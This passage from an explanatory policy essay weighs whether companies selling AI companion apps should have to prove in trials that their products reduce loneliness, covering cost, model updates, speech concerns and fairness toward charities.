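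Other proposals go further on harm. Mills reports that a California bill, SB 300, which cleared a legislative committee in August 2026, includes measures against manipulative design and emotional dependence. Even such a law would leave ordinary advertising law to govern claims of benefit. A company could disclose that its companion is AI and refer every suicidal user to a helpline while selling a product that leaves most users lonelier.

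### How strict the standard should be

The best argument for requiring trials is that customers can't judge the benefit for themselves. Someone who enjoys the chats but ends up lonelier, as in the French trial, might renew a subscription and recommend the app to friends. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) adds that the evidence on loneliness is mixed and that substituting AI for human relationships is a high-risk use. A lonely person who believes a false promise could waste money and time they might have spent with people.

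The most common objection to requiring this proof is cost. A trial needs about 1,210 recruits to detect an effect as small as the average benefit of befriending, allowing for 20% dropout. If each participant received $110, as in the Princeton team's study, payments alone would come to about $133,000, roughly what 1,100 Nomi subscribers would pay for a year at the 2024 price. A large company could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to, so a strict rule could protect established companies from new competitors.

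Delay is a more serious problem for software than for pills because a company may replace its language model several times during a year-long trial. The result would then describe a product that no longer exists. Requiring a new long trial after every update would be unreasonable. A company could instead run one long trial, then check after each major update that the new version has the same short-term effects. These checks would provide weaker evidence about lasting loneliness than a new long trial, but they would catch some changes for the worse.

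Others object that strict rules restrict speech. If a companion does help, banning its maker from saying so keeps useful information from lonely people. This concern is part of why the appeals court in the pomegranate case refused to require two trials for every claim. In a 2024 statement about targeted advertising, which Chow quotes, Ferguson also warned regulators against "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". But asking a company to prove that its product reduces loneliness doesn't involve telling users what to feel.

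Requiring proof from companies also raises a question of fairness, because befriending charities advertise against loneliness without proof that they reduce it. In the United States, charities face lighter federal rules because the FTC has little power over genuine ones. Britain's advertising code covers both charities and companies. A lighter standard is partly justified when a service is free, supervises its volunteers and gains nothing from keeping people longer than they need. But a charity that advertises a measured fall in loneliness should have the same evidence as a company.

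Companies can also limit what they have to prove by choosing their own claims. An app maker that has not run a clinical trial can advertise that its companion is available at three in the morning, remembers earlier conversations and costs $20 a month. It only has to show that these statements are true, and many lonely people may want the product for those reasons.
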